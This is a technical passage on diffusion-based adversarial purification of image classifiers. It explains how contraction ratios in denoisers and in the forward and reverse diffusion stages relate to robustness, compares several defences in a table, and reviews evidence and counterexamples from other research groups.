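In the forward stage of a diffusion purifier, the noise cancels out of the difference between the two images, which shrinks only to about 0.95 of its original size. Yuezhang and Wei give this ratio as 0.90, which is ᾱ rather than its square root, but both figures are far above the ratio of 0.3 at which robustness begins to appear.

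The reverse stage does nearly all the contracting. With the notation from the earlier description of DiffPure, the average ratio for one reverse step is approximately

(1/√αₜ) · [1 − (γₜ/d) · ∇·ε̂], where γₜ = (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ).

∇·ε̂ is the divergence of the network's noise estimate. The estimate is roughly the negative score, rescaled, so a positive divergence means that nearby score arrows point towards one another. The factors 1/√αₜ have a product of about 1/0.95 over the whole stage, which cancels the shrinkage from the forward stage. The forward noise can still affect the contraction indirectly, because it changes which images the network denoises.

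Yuezhang and Wei followed a random perturbation through the reverse stage. It shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the Gaussian simulation, but the details differed. They concluded that a Gaussian may not describe images well near the natural image manifold.

Other researchers had already found a similar effect in ordinary denoisers. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use an exact formula for the denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error. If the noise has variance s² and y is the noisy image, the matrix that multiplies a small change in y is

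Cov[x | y] / s².

The numerator measures how much uncertainty about the clean image x remains after seeing y. For Gaussian images, the factor in a direction with variance v is v/(v + s²), which is close to 1 when v is much larger than s² and close to 0 when v is much smaller.

The average factor also equals the share of the noise's squared error that the denoiser leaves. A denoiser that removes 95% of that error has an average factor of 0.05, so contraction in most directions is a by-product of good denoising.

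Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that trained networks shrink images along patterns adapted to each image, such as ripples that follow its contours. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 face photographs learned almost the same function, which suggests that the shrinking doesn't depend on the particular training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues didn't test whether the shrinking protects a classifier.

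### Noise and rounding on the same scale

Very different defences can be compared by their contraction ratios. The table uses CIFAR-10 images, random changes of up to 8/255 and fixed draws. The distances are approximate, and the rounding ratio is calculated for pixel values spread evenly within their bins.

| Operation | Distance from the original afterwards | Contraction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 levels | 1.1 | 1.8 |
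| Gaussian noise of scale 0.019 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DDIM, 100 steps | 2.8 | 0.281 |
| DDPM, 100 steps | 3.6 | 0.231 |
| Reverse stage only, 100 steps | 3.1 | 0.195 |

Noise and rounding keep the image much closer to the original, but they don't bring the clean and attacked versions closer together. If an attacker knows which noise was drawn, the noise only changes where the attacker's search starts.

With bins of width D and random changes of up to ε, where ε ≤ D, the ratio for rounding is √(1.5D/ε), which grows as the changes get smaller. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, which would wrongly suggest perfect contraction. To measure a defence with sudden jumps, researchers therefore have to use changes of a realistic size.

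A ratio of 1.8 means that the high recovery rates with 4-bit rounding didn't come from general contraction. Most of the extra length is scatter, so the ratio doesn't mean that rounding makes an attack 1.8 times as effective. Contraction can occur when an image's values already lie near the output levels, as in an MNIST digit, where the ratio can be close to zero.

### Average and worst-case directions

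Yuezhang and Wei's average ratio is stable. For DDPM it stayed between 0.230 and 0.239 for random perturbations from 2/255 to 16/255, and hardly varied between random seeds. But an attacker doesn't choose a direction at random. In the Gaussian simulation, a random perturbation kept 10% of its length, while one entirely in the wide directions would keep 90%.

Even an ideal denoiser can enlarge some differences. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two clean images a distance 2a apart. By the formula from Kadkhodaie and colleagues, the denoiser multiplies small differences in the direction between the clean images by a²/s², which exceeds 1 if a is larger than the noise scale s. A small change in that direction can therefore shift the output from one clean image towards the other.

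Trained denoisers stretch some differences between nearby images. *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization* (2022) tested DRUNet, a widely used denoising network, on a set of colour photographs and measured a largest stretch of 2.76 with noise of 20/255. Training the network to keep this figure below 1 made it much worse at denoising. *Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play* (2021) tracked essentially the same ratio as Yuezhang and Wei, but between successive images in a restoration procedure, and found that it sometimes rose above 1.

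A denoiser can be designed so that it never enlarges the difference between two images. In *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, Shukla and Nair (2026) did this by building a network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant below 1. On colour images, the network's signal-to-noise score was typically 0.8–1.5 decibels below that of the best unconstrained network, which corresponds to about 20–40% more squared error.

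This guarantee provides only limited protection for a classifier. A constant just below 1 prevents differences between images from growing, but robustness in Yuezhang and Wei's experiments required a ratio of about 0.3 or less. Shukla and Nair's network is designed to preserve coarse image content, so an attacker could put the perturbation there. They tested the network on image restoration, not on classification under attack.

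Theory about complete diffusion models also points to uneven contraction. In *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied watermarks hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise. They derived upper limits on how much the DDIM reverse process and its inverse can stretch differences, and both limits were above 1. They argue that preventing all stretching would reduce the variety of images the process can generate. These are worst-case limits for generating an image from pure noise, so they don't show how much a 100-step purifier stretches differences.

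The attack results suggest that worst-case directions had only a modest effect in Yuezhang and Wei's tests. For the reverse stage alone, the measured accuracy of 34.9% is roughly what their predictions would give for a ratio of 0.21, and the measured average ratio was 0.195. Either the directions that fool the classifier shrink almost as much as random ones, or the attacks were too weak to find directions that shrink less. Measuring the ratio for adversarial perturbations from a stronger attack would help decide between these explanations.

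### Evidence from other groups

The evidence for a relationship between contraction and robustness comes mainly from Yuezhang and Wei's 15 results, which all use one diffusion model and one classifier. Other groups have tested parts of the explanation.

The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* are close to a direct test of contraction, because their baseline is an average of several anchor points. Yuezhang and Wei measured a ratio of 0.147 on ImageNet. At that ratio, the 16/255 changes in *Shared Vulnerabilities* would produce a typical response of about 2.4/255, just above its 2/255 limit for a "purified" pixel. The scarcity of purified pixels is therefore compatible with strong contraction, although random variation between runs could also explain it.

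*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that compressing a clean image shrinks the region around it in which the classifier gives the correct label, so an attacker who changes the image after compression needs a smaller perturbation. If the anchor point lies closer to a boundary than the original did, contraction helps less. Yuezhang and Wei found only a small effect of this kind for diffusion purifiers with up to 100 steps, but it could be larger for heavy JPEG compression.

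The clearest counterexample is the purifier in *Stochastic Security*, which takes 1,500 small steps that follow the gradient of a learned density and add fresh noise. Its measured Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which two nearby paths separate, was slightly positive, so nearby images eventually spread apart. The defence still kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA with EOT at 8/255.

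The paper attributes this partly to chaos, which makes the attacker's gradients uninformative. That would be gradient masking. The attack also used the identity approximation, which works poorly when a defence changes images substantially. But the paper also suggests a mechanism that could provide real protection. The steps may wander within a region of similar images that all have the same label, so the two outputs can differ considerably and still be classified the same way. Contraction would then be only one way to protect a label. An attack with exact gradients and known random draws would show how much of the 54.9% remains.
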